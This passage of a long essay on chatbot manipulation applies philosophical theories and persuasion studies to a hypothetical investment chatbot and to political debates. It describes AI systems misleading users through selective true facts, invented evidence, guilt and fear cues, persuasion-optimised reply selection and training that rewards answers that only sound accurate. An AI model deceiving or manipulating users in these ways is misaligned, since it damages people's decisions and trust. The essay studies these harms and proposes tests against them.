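Klenk's definition seems to count dressing up for a job interview as manipulative, because applicants wear suits to make a good impression rather than to reveal reasons for hiring them. Yet Noggle used this as an example of influence that does not look manipulative. Klenk admits that the definition covers much of ordinary commerce, and replies that manipulative influence need not be wrong. That reply is consistent, but an examiner would then need another standard to identify the wrongful cases. Klenk also sees a risk that all generative AI would count as manipulative, which would make the definition useless for distinguishing manipulative chatbots from others.

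### Manipulation without a manipulator

In their chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken and two co-authors start instead from theories that define manipulation by its effects, such as making someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of ideals. These theories do not require a manipulator with intentions, but they count too many things as manipulation. For example, Jane, who is superstitious about cracks in the pavement, mistakes a streak of mud for a crack and anxiously steps around it. The mud caused a false belief and an unreasonable fear, but it would be absurd to say that it manipulated her.

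Pepp and colleagues therefore add a condition. Something a person or system does counts as manipulation only if it happens partly because it tends to influence this target, or similar ones, in that way. The fact that cracks frighten people does not explain why the mud looks like one. But Facebook's advertising algorithm shows a user a particular advertisement partly because similar users tend to click on it. The condition also covers people who manipulate without meaning to. In a case from Kate Manne, Joan sends lavish gifts to relatives who neglect her. She has no conscious wish to make them feel guilty, but she probably sends the gifts partly because they have that effect.

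This condition cannot identify manipulation on its own, and Pepp and colleagues don't claim that it can. Good teachers also meet it, since they use clear examples because these tend to convince students. The condition excludes accidental influences, but an examiner still needs an account of what makes an influence bad. Pepp and colleagues also don't insist that they have captured what people ordinarily mean by "manipulation". They find it most promising to ask which concept would be most useful. Regulators would gain little by pursuing accidental influences, but they can act against a system that keeps influencing people in a harmful way because doing so is effective.

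### Graff's case for autonomy risk

Graff prefers not to decide whether online systems manipulate people. In his main example, Alice scrolls through Sharely, a fictional social network. Photographs of friends at parties make her feel that she stays at home too much. Then an advertisement for concert tickets appears, because Sharely's algorithm has learnt that people like her click on such advertisements in the evening after seeing such photographs. She buys two tickets. If her friend Brandon had happened to invite her at that moment, she might have decided no more rationally, but he would not have manipulated her.

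Graff doubts that anyone can establish the obvious difference, that somebody at Sharely meant to exploit her mood. Philosophers dispute whether companies have intentions, perhaps no individual employee foresaw the effect, and attributing intentions to an algorithm is even more controversial. Pepp and colleagues avoid this difficulty by looking for an explanation instead of an intention. Graff objects that a neural network's outputs are often impossible to explain, and that this should not excuse the company.

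In his view, online influence is wrong, unless something outweighs the wrong, if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could have refrained. He compares this to negligence. It is wrong to expose people to asbestos whether or not any of them develops cancer. To say what is at risk, he sets out two conditions for autonomy:

- People must be able to act for normative reasons, which are facts that really count in favour of what they do. Someone who goes to a dentist for pain relief is mistaken about having such a reason if the dentist bribed their way through dental school and cannot help.
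- People's reasons must cohere with their commitments, projects and life plans. Suppose Alice has decided to spend her free evenings learning French. A concert may be worth going to, but if Sharely keeps tempting her out whenever she feels insecure, she will not learn much French.

Both conditions are matters of degree, and one evening out hardly affects either. Graff worries about the pattern over time. His view is therefore more useful for judging version C, where the chatbot has had months to draw Dana away from her plans, than for judging a single purchase. He says his account can give reason for concern but cannot settle individual cases. He also wrote about social media feeds, not private conversations, although a chatbot rewarded for sales might learn to exploit moods in much the same way.

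If manipulation can leave autonomy intact, as Klenk and Hancock also argue in *Autonomy and online manipulation* (2019), a regulator who dropped the concept of manipulation and looked only for risks to autonomy would miss some manipulation. For example, the chatbot in version B may wrong Dana that evening without affecting her general ability to run her life.

### The transcript test

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) defines manipulative outputs as those likely to influence people by exploiting their biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage their decision-making. To test for this, a rater can start with the chatbot's messages, noting what reason each passage gives Dana for or against buying the fund. The rater also marks passages that push her by other means, such as guilt, flattery or false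 urgency.

Version A passes. In version B, a rater who looked only for pressure might find nothing, because the chatbot never hurries or flatters her. The problem is its selection of facts, so the rater also has to compare the conversation with the fund's record and look for important reasons that the chatbot left out. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, includes a similar comparison in its measure of deception. Auditors choose the documents and facts to treat as the truth, and a reply can fail either by contradicting them or by presenting something as more settled than they support. Version B would probably fail for overstating certainty, since the chatbot made the fund look more dependable than its record justified. *ASSERT* leaves out intention because auditors can't determine it from a transcript.

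Klenk doubts that anyone can identify manipulation from a text at all. The sentence "you promised to give it to me!" may be part of a guilt trip or an innocent conversation, depending on why someone said it. This is a good objection to software that flags suspicious words. It is weaker against a rater who has the whole conversation and the fund's record, but even that rater could not tell Gorin's politician from a sincere one who gave the same speech. The test at least takes little enough effort that researchers can count such techniques in many conversations, though a count does not show how much the techniques influenced anyone.

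### Harmless shortcuts

A rater who marked everything that bypassed deliberation as manipulative would mark far too much. As Klenk points out, people often accept what a trusted source tells them without thinking it through. They also rely on rules of thumb, such as choosing the option they recognise. Neither habit means they are being manipulated. Similarly, a passenger who shouts a warning at a driver isn't manipulating the driver, even though the warning doesn't invite reflection. This objection helps explain the appeal of a standard like Tarsney's, which compares what people believe or choose with what they would endorse after informed reflection, and so does not require them to deliberate at the time.

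People can respond to reasons without deliberating. Someone who trusts their pharmacist is taking a shortcut, but they would stop if the advice kept making them ill, and the advice itself normally depends on what is good for them. Choosing a familiar option is sensible when familiar options tend to be better. Klenk similarly defends his own definition by noting that we often have perfectly good reasons for unreflective thoughts, feelings and behaviour. For example, a driver who brakes without thinking may have an excellent reason to brake. So the rater should mark a shortcut only if it is a poor guide in that case, or if the system would have used it whether or not it was a good guide.

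Dana's trust in version C could be a harmless shortcut. That depends on whether the chatbot would have recommended a bad fund just as readily, which the transcript of one conversation cannot show.

### The selection test

To judge whether a chatbot's reply shows indifference to revealing reasons to the user, an examiner has to ask what explains the reply. This means reading the operator's instruction, finding out what the developer rewarded in training, and checking how the company chose between versions of the product. Klenk suggests comparing the actual output with what the system would have produced if the aim had been to reveal reasons to this user. A large difference would be a sign of indifference.

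That comparison is mostly guesswork with a human adviser, but an examiner can rerun a chatbot with and without its instruction. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes a similar way to test what an algorithmic system believes, by changing its inputs and observing whether its behaviour changes. Pepp and colleagues add a legal advantage, which is that a court could regulate a manipulative machine without deciding whether it has beliefs or intentions, whereas regulating manipulative people would require fallible judgements about theirs.

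Suppose the examiner prepares two fact sheets about the fund. The good one shows low fees and steady returns, and the bad one shows high fees and the year the fund lost a third of its value. The examiner gives each sheet to the chatbot in 100 fresh conversations, first without the company's instruction and then with it. The examiner also counts how often the chatbot mentions the bad year when given the bad sheet. The figures below are invented.

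| Chatbot | Recommends fund, good sheet | Recommends fund, bad sheet | Mentions bad year, bad sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 60 | 8 | 95 |
| Instruction, as in version A | 96 | 91 | 97 |
| Instruction, as in versions B and C | 96 | 91 | 12 |

Without the instruction, the chatbot's recommendation depends on the facts, but with it the chatbot recommends the fund almost regardless of them. Suppose that before the chat Dana thinks it 40% likely that the fund resembles the good sheet, which is odds of 2 to 3. By Bayes' rule, a recommendation should multiply those odds by the chatbot's rate of recommending the fund for the good sheet divided by its rate for the bad one. Without the instruction this ratio is 60/8, or 7.5, which would raise her odds to 5 to 1, about 83%. With the instruction it is 96/91, or about 1.05, which would raise her estimate only to 41%. Trusting the chatbot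 would therefore be a good shortcut only without the instruction.

The last column shows whether Dana has anything besides the recommendation to go on. In version A the recommendation is nearly worthless as evidence, but the chatbot also tells her about the bad year, so she can weigh the reasons herself. In version B she gets neither a reliable recommendation nor that fact. The figures for version C are the same as for B because the chatbot behaves the same way. But after months of companionship she probably puts more weight on the recommendation, so its unreliability matters more.

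The examiner only has to decide that high fees and heavy losses count against buying the fund, not whether Dana should buy it. Political questions would be harder, because people disagree about what counts as a reason. The experiment takes 600 conversations, which software could run and score cheaply. It is also fairly hard to evade by rewording the instruction, because it measures how the chatbot responds to the facts.

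### Opaque models and mixed objectives

If the slant comes from training, there is no instruction to remove. Carroll and colleagues describe how to look for its source with a causal influence diagram, which maps how a system's actions affect the world and, through it, the system's reward. A system has an incentive to change people's beliefs if a path from its actions to its reward runs through those beliefs. If the developer rewarded the chatbot for purchases, the path runs through customers' beliefs about the fund. If paid evaluators scored its answers for accuracy, the path runs through the evaluators' beliefs, so training could reward answers that only sound accurate.

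A system may not act on an incentive, because its training may have been too short or its data too limited for it to learn how. A slant can also come from imitated text, so Carroll and colleagues recommend examining the whole training process, not just the objective. They also note that a system trained to maximise reward over a long period has more opportunities to influence people gradually, which is a reason to ask how long that period was for Dana's companion.

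Graff's complaint about neural networks is strong when the aim is to explain one particular reply, but weaker when the aim is to explain why a system tends to produce replies of a certain kind. Graff relies on an explanation of the second kind when he argues that social media algorithms are dangerous because companies train them to increase clicks and viewing time. The fact-sheet experiment also works without an understanding of the model's internal workings, although it can only show how the chatbot responds to facts the examiner thought of changing.

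Chatbots with mixed objectives are harder to test. A developer may have rewarded accuracy, politeness and user approval before the company added an instruction to sell. Each of these objectives partly explains almost everything the chatbot writes, so nearly every reply will meet Pepp and colleagues' condition. Removing the instruction isolates the company's contribution, but isolating the effect of rewarding user approval would require retraining the model without that reward, which few outside examiners could afford.

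### Honest messages from a system built to persuade

In version A, Dana hears the main reasons on both sides, but an examiner who read only the instruction would condemn it along with B and C, because the company wants to sell the fund in all three. On Klenk's view, the examiner has to ask why the chatbot is balanced. The company may have told it always to explain the main risks, whatever the effect on sales. In that case, the aim of revealing reasons explains the chatbot's method, even though the wish to sell explains its recommendation. Or the company may have tried several pitches and found that customers who hear about the risks trust the chatbot more and buy more. The chatbot would then be like Gorin's politician, and so would a model that a developer had rewarded directly for changing people's minds, however accurate its arguments.

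An examiner can tell these apart by simulating customers with whom honesty would not help make a sale. One might say they panic at any mention of losses, and another that they never check what they read. If those conversations leave out the bad year, the balanced picture Dana received was a sales technique.

It would still be odd to tell Dana that the chatbot manipulated her. She had the facts she needed, could weigh them, and bought the fund for reasons that counted in its favour. Klenk and Gorin can reply that she was lucky, because the same system would have misled her if she had been easier to frighten. They are right about the system, and a regulator deciding whether to allow the product should take that seriously. But if Dana complains about her own purchase, the transcript is better evidence of how the chatbot treated her.

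## Is persuasion by facts enough to respect reason

Dana's fund has a short record that anyone can look up, but political conversations are harder to examine. A chatbot arguing for a rent freeze can make dozens of checkable claims in a few minutes, most of them true and nearly all in favor of the freeze.

One view is that persuading people with facts respects them because it offers them reasons. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) contrasts giving people reasons they can inspect with manipulating them by deception. Others would first ask whether the claims are true and what the chatbot left out. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* (Argyle) points out that the ideal of yielding to the better argument works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. On Klenk's indifference view, even a wholly accurate case can be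 manipulative if the system chose it only because it persuades.

### What made the chatbots persuasive

The largest body of evidence comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which adults in the UK discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. The researchers report 76,977 participants, although Simon gives the number as more than 42,000. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared these participants with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. They used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and a version with web search to score each claim for accuracy. On a sample of messages, these scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional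 fact-checkers.

Each model followed one of eight instructions. The basic instruction, to be as persuasive as possible, moved people by 8.34 percentage points (pp), while an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.60 pp, more than any other. Appealing to people's own moral values and drawing out their views before arguing both did worse than the basic instruction. Across the eight instructions, Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.30 pp of persuasion. This seems encouraging because it suggests that people respond more to evidence than to rhetorical tricks.

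The same researchers also trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's belief. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest prediction without checking whether it was true. With Llama, Meta's family of open models, this method increased persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by about two percentage points.

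Other gains in persuasiveness came with larger losses in accuracy. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 percentage points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was more than 12 percentage points lower. When instructed to use facts and evidence, the March version made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With the other instructions, it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate.

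Persuasion and accuracy do not always conflict. Among models with the same conversational training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 persuasive dialogues made them more accurate but no more persuasive. In a smaller experiment with written texts, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) found that imitating persuasive arguments did increase persuasiveness, but that further training on which arguments had persuaded people most did not increase it further. So it is hard to predict which training will make a model persuasive.

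The false claims probably did not make the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on the study, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". A model that keeps adding facts may run out of accurate ones and start making false claims without anyone intending it to.

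Still, people come away with false beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive. These moved people by 15.9 percentage points, compared with 9.4 on average. They contained 22.1 claims each, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% on average. That is roughly six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one. A month after people had talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

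### Voters and uneven accuracy

Lin and colleagues found smaller effects in an election. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024, according to Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025). Nature Asia reports that participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, or by nearly 4 according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. About a third of the effect remained a month later. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, where people presumably had weaker loyalties, the shifts reached double figures.

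Lin and colleagues compared 27 persuasion strategies and found that supplying factual information was one of the best predictors of success. They told the chatbots to stick to the facts, and most of the claims were accurate. But in the United States, Canada and Poland, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones.

This is a problem for anyone who wants a neutral test. An examiner who applied the same accuracy standard to both sides would fail more of the right-leaning conversations, and people on the right might reasonably suspect the fact-checkers of bias. The examiner could publish each disputed claim with the evidence against it, but could not promise equal failure rates. The difference in accuracy also shows that telling a model to be truthful does not ensure that every listener gets equally good reasons.

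### Twenty-two seconds a claim

Simon's distinction supports these chatbots only if people have a real chance to inspect the reasons. In the 2025 experiments, the models that made the most claims made about 25 per conversation, and conversations lasted about nine minutes, which leaves about 22 seconds per claim. This estimate is rough because nine minutes is the average for all conversations, and those with the most claims may have lasted longer.

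More recent experiments give a similar figure. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared human persuaders with AI systems that included GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The AI made about 37 claims per conversation, and the median conversation lasted 14 minutes, or about 23 seconds per claim. The AI sent between six and seven replies averaging 294 words, or about 1,900 words in total. Reading them at 240 words a minute would take about eight minutes, leaving about ten seconds per claim for checking, thinking and typing an answer.

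Participants were bad at noticing errors. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of its claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot.

People can look up a chatbot's claims afterwards, but usually nobody else reads the private conversation and can catch mistakes they miss. Few people check a newspaper's claims as they read either, though other readers can catch its mistakes and a rival may be glad to report them.

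In the same experiments, AI beat 56 elite debaters by 4.6 percentage points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours and could win cash bonuses. Hackenburg and colleagues then slowed the AI to a debater's pace, so that it sent replies of about 50 words after a wait of about 92 seconds. Its number of claims fell from about 37 to 12, and it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

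The result is equally compatible with the fast AI overwhelming people and with people weighing what they heard, since a careful listener should also find 12 good reasons less convincing than 37. To test whether speed mattered, researchers could deliver all 37 claims slowly, perhaps over several days. If the effect shrank by more than ordinary forgetting would explain, speed probably contributed to the original effect.

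Some evidence counts against the idea that the AI overwhelmed people. Psychologists generally expect opinions formed without much thought to fade faster. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, but it had kept at least as large a share of its original size as the human persuaders' effect, which was no longer detectable. The number of claims also predicted which humans were more persuasive. If making many claims quickly fails to respect reason, then competitive debaters also fail to respect it, though to a lesser degree.

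### When facts do not help

Facts may not always be what persuades people. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people, on the US minimum wage and on college tuition for illegal immigrants. They measured the change in the share of people who took the chatbot's side, so their figures cannot be compared with average movement on a 0 to 100 scale. In the second experiment, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive at 18.7 percentage points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5 at 15.6, Google's Gemini 3 at 14.7 and xAI's Grok 4 at 11.8.

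Chen and colleagues also gave some of the models the instruction that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025. It raised Claude's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points and Grok's from 10.4 to 13.7, but it cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. Across the conversations, citing sources and numbers was not clearly associated with changes of opinion. Urging people to do something, such as calling their state representative, had the strongest association.

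When chatbots admitted uncertainty and trade-offs, the changes were smaller. The researchers did not assign the strategies at random, so chatbots may have hedged more when someone resisted them. But if hedging itself makes a chatbot less persuasive, a system that selects replies for persuasion will tend to remove the caveats that made version A honest, though the remaining claims could all be true.

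An examiner therefore can't assume that a conversation full of facts persuaded someone through those facts. The examiner can ask people which claims changed their minds, or remove particular claims from the conversation and see whether the effect shrinks. Lin and colleagues did something similar by forbidding a model to use facts, although Chen and colleagues warn that such a ban may make the model worse in other ways.

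### True claims for false conclusions

Conspiracy theories are a harder test, because most of them are false. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that conversations with a chatbot could reduce belief in them. In later experiments, Costello and colleagues had chatbots argue for conspiracy theories as well as against them. The version of GPT-4o without safeguards reduced belief by 12.1 points when it argued against a theory, and increased belief by about as much when it argued in favour. Participants also rated the arguments in favour as stronger and more informative than the arguments against. So people's impression that they have heard good reasons is a poor guide to whether the reasons were good.

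The researchers then told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for the theories, the share of its claims that were false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the increase in belief fell from 11.9 to 4.55 points. Arguing against the theories still lowered belief by about 11 points, so a simple instruction made the model clearly more persuasive when it argued for the truth than when it argued against it.

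But part of the drop came from conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was still 64% of the standard model's. An AI fact-checker had rated 91% of these theories false. Costello and colleagues describe the model as paltering, or misleading people with true statements.

This is hard to reconcile with a rule that a message passes if every claim in it is true. A few false claims remained, but belief in the theories rose by 11.5 points even in the quarter of the standard model's conversations with the most accurate claims. The chatbot in version B misled Dana in the same way.

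Most of the newer models that Costello and colleagues tested also misled people. When the researchers allowed them to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theory by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. About 41% of Claude's claims were false, compared with over 80% for the other two, which again suggests that persuasion doesn't depend on the amount of lying. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

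### One dialogue, several verdicts

Suppose Dana discusses a rent freeze with a chatbot that drafts a dozen replies at each turn and sends the one most likely to change her mind. It makes 25 claims in favour of the freeze, ten of them false, and her agreement rises from 50 to 62. In a second version, the chatbot's 25 claims all still favour the freeze but are all true, and her agreement rises by the same amount. The theories are applied to both versions below.

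| Test | Ten false claims | All claims true |
|---|---|---|
| Asking Dana whether she endorses her view | Passes | Passes |
| Tarsney's comparison with her informed view | Depends where that view lies | Depends where that view lies |
| Disclosure, after Christman | Probably fails | Depends whether she rejects her view on learning of the selection |
| Capacity, after Mele | Passes if she had a fair chance to question it | Passes if she had a fair chance to question it |
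| Unaided defence, after Westlund | Probably passes | Probably passes |
| Reading the transcript | Fails | Fails if it omits important reasons |
| Klenk's indifference view | Fails | Fails |

Tarsney's test gives the most surprising results. If Dana would settle on 65 under semi-ideal conditions, the chatbot moved her closer to that figure, so its effect on her view passes in both versions, even the one with ten false claims. If she would settle on 45, it fails in both, even the one where every claim is true. An examiner who cares about the individual claims would have to apply the test to each one separately, because Dana may hold ten new false beliefs about housing and still have a better view of the rent freeze.

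The capacity test depends on what counts as a fair chance. Dana can stop the chatbot and ask for a source, and it may well give her one. But questioning all 25 claims would take hours, so she has to choose which ones to trust. She would have to do the same with a well-informed friend, but a friend probably would not have picked each sentence from a dozen drafts for its likely effect on her.

Westlund's test is more lenient, because Dana now has plenty of reasons to repeat, and she may be willing to reconsider them. Another result from Costello and colleagues suggests the test might still detect something. They asked participants to draft social media posts and say how likely they were to share them. After chatbots argued against a conspiracy theory, the share of people who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. After Claude and Grok argued for one, that share rose by less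 than 9 points, and chance could explain the increase. Perhaps people were less ready to answer for the beliefs these chatbots had given them. Or they may have been embarrassed to post about conspiracies, whatever they believed.

The theories differ most on the second version, in which every claim is true. Simon's distinction seems to favour the chatbot, because the chatbot gives Dana real reasons and does not lie to her. On Klenk's view, the chatbot is at fault for how it chose the claims. That verdict seems too harsh if Dana hears an equally good case against the freeze the next day, as with the barrister and the jury. It is more convincing if Dana gets most of her information about housing from this chatbot, because she may never hear the other side.

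Hackenburg and colleagues suggest comparing AI persuasion with whatever it replaces, since much political advocacy is already selective or misleading. A regulator could sensibly use this comparison to decide whether to allow a chatbot. It doesn't settle whether the chatbot treated Dana properly, because a dishonest leaflet is still dishonest when a rival leaflet is worse.

### What would survive correction

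Researchers could measure how much of a change in opinion survives when people learn what was wrong with the case they heard. They would first correct only the false claims, in short neutral statements. They would then supply the most important facts the chatbot had left out, and ask for a new rating after each step. A comparison group doing an unrelated task would again show how much of the change fades on its own.

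Suppose agreement rises from 50% to 62% after the chat. In the comparison group, it then slips to 61%. In the other group, it falls to 59% after the corrections and to 53% after the missing facts. Of the 12-point rise, fading accounts for 1 point, the false claims for 2 and the omissions for 6, while the other 3 points remain. A fact-check would catch only the 2 points due to false claims. If agreement had stayed at 59% after people learned the missing facts, it would be hard to argue that the selection of facts had misled them very much.

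Such results could settle whether true claims are enough to protect people from being misled. They could not refute Klenk's view, which isn't about effects, but they could show how often influence that is indifferent to reasons also misleads people. If systems that select replies for persuasion nearly always changed people's minds in ways that correction reversed, a regulator could treat that selection method as a warning sign without accepting Klenk's definition.

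Costello and colleagues have already run part of this experiment. In their study of newer models, people had a corrective conversation after a first chatbot had argued either for or against a conspiracy theory. The correction reversed the increases in belief but preserved the reductions. We would expect this if the reductions rested on better reasons than the increases did. But the correction was itself a conversation with a persuasive AI, and it concerned false claims, not omissions.

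Short written statements would reduce the first problem. To address the omissions, supporters and opponents of the rent freeze could each nominate five facts, as with the reading list for Tarsney's test. Researchers could then vary which side's facts come first, in case people give more weight to whichever side they read last.

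## Should a test look at techniques or at effects

Corrections show how a one-sided case affected people's beliefs, and Tarsney's test also looks at the outcome. Reasons-based and historical accounts look instead at how a person's mind changed, so a chatbot can pass one kind of test and fail the other.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* distinguishes process harm from outcome harm. Good arguments may persuade someone to give a child a nutritious meal that contains something the child is allergic to. The outcome is harmful, but nothing was wrong with the process. When a fitness coach shames a client into exercising, the process is harmful even though the exercise is healthy.

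The paper recommends focusing on techniques rather than outcomes. People largely agree that manipulative techniques are objectionable, whereas the same outcome can be good for one person and bad for another. For example, a chatbot that persuades its users to count calories may help most of them but harm one who is already underweight. Outcomes also have many causes. The paper predicts that manipulative techniques will lead to bad outcomes because they make people worse at choosing. If so, developers could protect users from both the techniques and the bad outcomes by counting manipulative techniques in transcripts, which is much easier than finding out what happened to the users.

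### The Gemini experiments

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested whether the use of manipulative techniques is associated with larger effects on people. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and they studied its model Gemini 3 Pro. They measured propensity, which is how often the model uses manipulative cues, and efficacy, which is how much people change their beliefs or behaviour afterwards. They call the second measure "persuasive" efficacy because it includes changes caused by good arguments.

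Nine experiments with 10,101 participants covered public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. In the finance task, which was close to Dana's situation, British participants divided an imaginary £1,000 between a safe fund and a riskier one, and the model argued for one of the two. In the health task, people chose between two food supplements, and in the policy task they considered proposals such as letting the police use live facial recognition.

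Participants rated their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic and then rated their opinion again. About a third of them learned by reading cards that favoured one side. The rest had at least five exchanges with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of moving their opinion in one direction. For half of these people, Gemini's prompt also included instructions to use specific manipulative cues. For the other half, it included only the goal and an instruction not to invent information or deceive anyone.

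Afterwards the researchers let participants act on their opinions. Participants could sign a petition or donate part of their bonus to a campaign, invest a bonus in their chosen funds, or give up some of it for a trial of the supplement. The campaigns, funds and supplements were fictitious, as participants learned at the end.

The researchers counted eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear, by exaggerating or inventing dangers
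- false promises
- false urgency or scarcity
- pressure to conform
- othering and maligning, which includes unfairly blaming a group
- creating doubt about the person's environment, such as the news media or the people around them
- creating doubt about the person's own perception or memory

### More cues, similar effects

Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in the policy conversations. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when it was prompted to use them and in 8.8% when it was not. The table shows these rates beside what people did, using percentages calculated from the published counts. "Strengthened" covers people who started neutral or on the model's side and moved at least half of the remaining distance towards it. "Switched" covers people who started on the other side and crossed the midpoint.

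| Policy experiments | Cards | Gemini, goal only | Gemini, told to use cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a cue | | 8.8% | 30.3% |
| Strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Switched | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Signed the petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The share of replies with cues more than tripled, but none of the four outcomes differed significantly between the two Gemini conditions. The cues may still have had some effect. With about 670 people in each group, the results are compatible with the cues raising the figure for strengthened beliefs by up to about 6 points or lowering it by up to about 4. But if cues were the main source of Gemini's influence, we would expect a much larger difference between the conditions.

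Three of the twelve comparisons across the three subjects showed a difference. In finance, beliefs strengthened for 49% of the people whose Gemini was instructed to use cues and 42% of the others. In health, beliefs strengthened for 59% of the first group and 50% of the second, and 55% of the first group switched, compared with 41% of the second.

The cause of these exceptions is unclear. Nobody counted cues in the finance and health conversations, and the researchers mention a ban on deception only for the goal-only prompt, so more frequent falsehoods might explain the differences as well as the cues would. The health results are also odd because Gemini with only a goal strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did (50% against 58%). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safeguards on health topics may have made it stick closely to its prompt, and participants found it repetitive.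 The instruction to use cues may have helped just by making its conversation livelier.

Gemini's influence was greatest in finance, where the cards strengthened the beliefs of only 17% of people. The researchers suggest as one explanation that conversation helped people understand the technical details. If so, some of the largest effects in the study came from people learning something, which does not suggest manipulation.

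Effects also varied between countries. India differed significantly from Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health experiments, Indian participants were more willing to commit money, although their beliefs strengthened less often. The country figures combine all the conditions, so they may partly reflect how ready people in each country are to sign or pay for things. Still, a developer could not assume that a model with little effect on people in Britain would have little effect on people in India.

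### Fear, guilt and doubt

Akbulut and colleagues also found that people were less likely to move towards Gemini's goal in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their beliefs in conversations where it cast doubt on their environment or maligned a group.

These correlations don't establish that fear backfires or that doubt works. Gemini may have appealed to fear because someone was already resisting. Some topics may also invite both fear and stubbornness, and longer conversations give a model more opportunities to use any cue. Eight cues and four outcomes allow up to 32 correlations, and one or two of them would pass the usual threshold for significance by chance. The researchers did not correct for this because they were looking for effects worth exploring.

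Some cues correlated with more change and others with less, which is a reason not to add them all into one score. To find out what a cue does, researchers would have to assign it at random. For example, a chatbot could give everyone the same facts about a fund, and researchers could toss a coin to decide whether its third reply also contained an appeal to guilt.

The link between techniques and effects is much clearer in experiments with simulated users. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) had 13 language models advise a user played by GPT-4o in 1,000 scenarios. A second copy of GPT-4o scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation strategies. The more manipulative the conversations, the less the simulated user resisted, with a correlation of about -0.89. Emotional blackmail was among the strategies most strongly linked to the simulated user giving in, whereas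 appeals to guilt and fear were linked to less change in real people.

The results from real people are better evidence than those from simulated users. The correlation of -0.89 comes from only 65 averages, one for each model in each type of scenario, and averaging usually makes correlations look stronger. GPT-4o may also give in to emotional blackmail because characters in stories often do. Simulated users can also change how the persuader behaves. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced human participants with a language model, cues appeared in 64.5% of Gemini's replies, up from 30.3%.

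### What the list leaves out

The eight cues come from *A Mechanism-Based Approach*, which drew on published research and on workshops with academics in fields such as philosophy, linguistics and economics. The paper groups the ways AI systems persuade into six mechanisms: trust and rapport, anthropomorphism, personalisation, deception, manipulative strategies, and changes to how a choice is presented. Akbulut and colleagues consulted experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics, and kept the cues the experts considered most important for tracking threats to people's ability to deliberate.

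Nearly all eight belong to the group of manipulative strategies. Cherry-picking (selecting or leaving out relevant information) appears in the original paper under the presentation of choices but is not one of the eight. Flattery and expressions of emotional closeness, which appear under trust and rapport, are also missing.

So version B of Dana's conversation would probably score zero. The chatbot mentions rising house prices, which worry her, but does not exaggerate them, so this would not count as an appeal to fear. It also puts no pressure on her and promises nothing false. Version C would also score zero for the final conversation. A chatbot that honestly but clumsily told Dana that most people her age have started saving could score worse than either, because the remark could count as pressure to conform.

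A longer list would help, but not every item on it would be a sign of manipulation. *A Mechanism-Based Approach* ranks mechanisms by how likely they are to harm the process, with deception near the top and personalisation at the bottom.

### AI judges

There were too many conversations to read by hand, so Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to judge them. They included examples of the cues in its prompt, and the model marked which cues each reply contained. The overall score is the share of replies with at least one cue, so a reply that combines guilt, fear and false urgency counts once.

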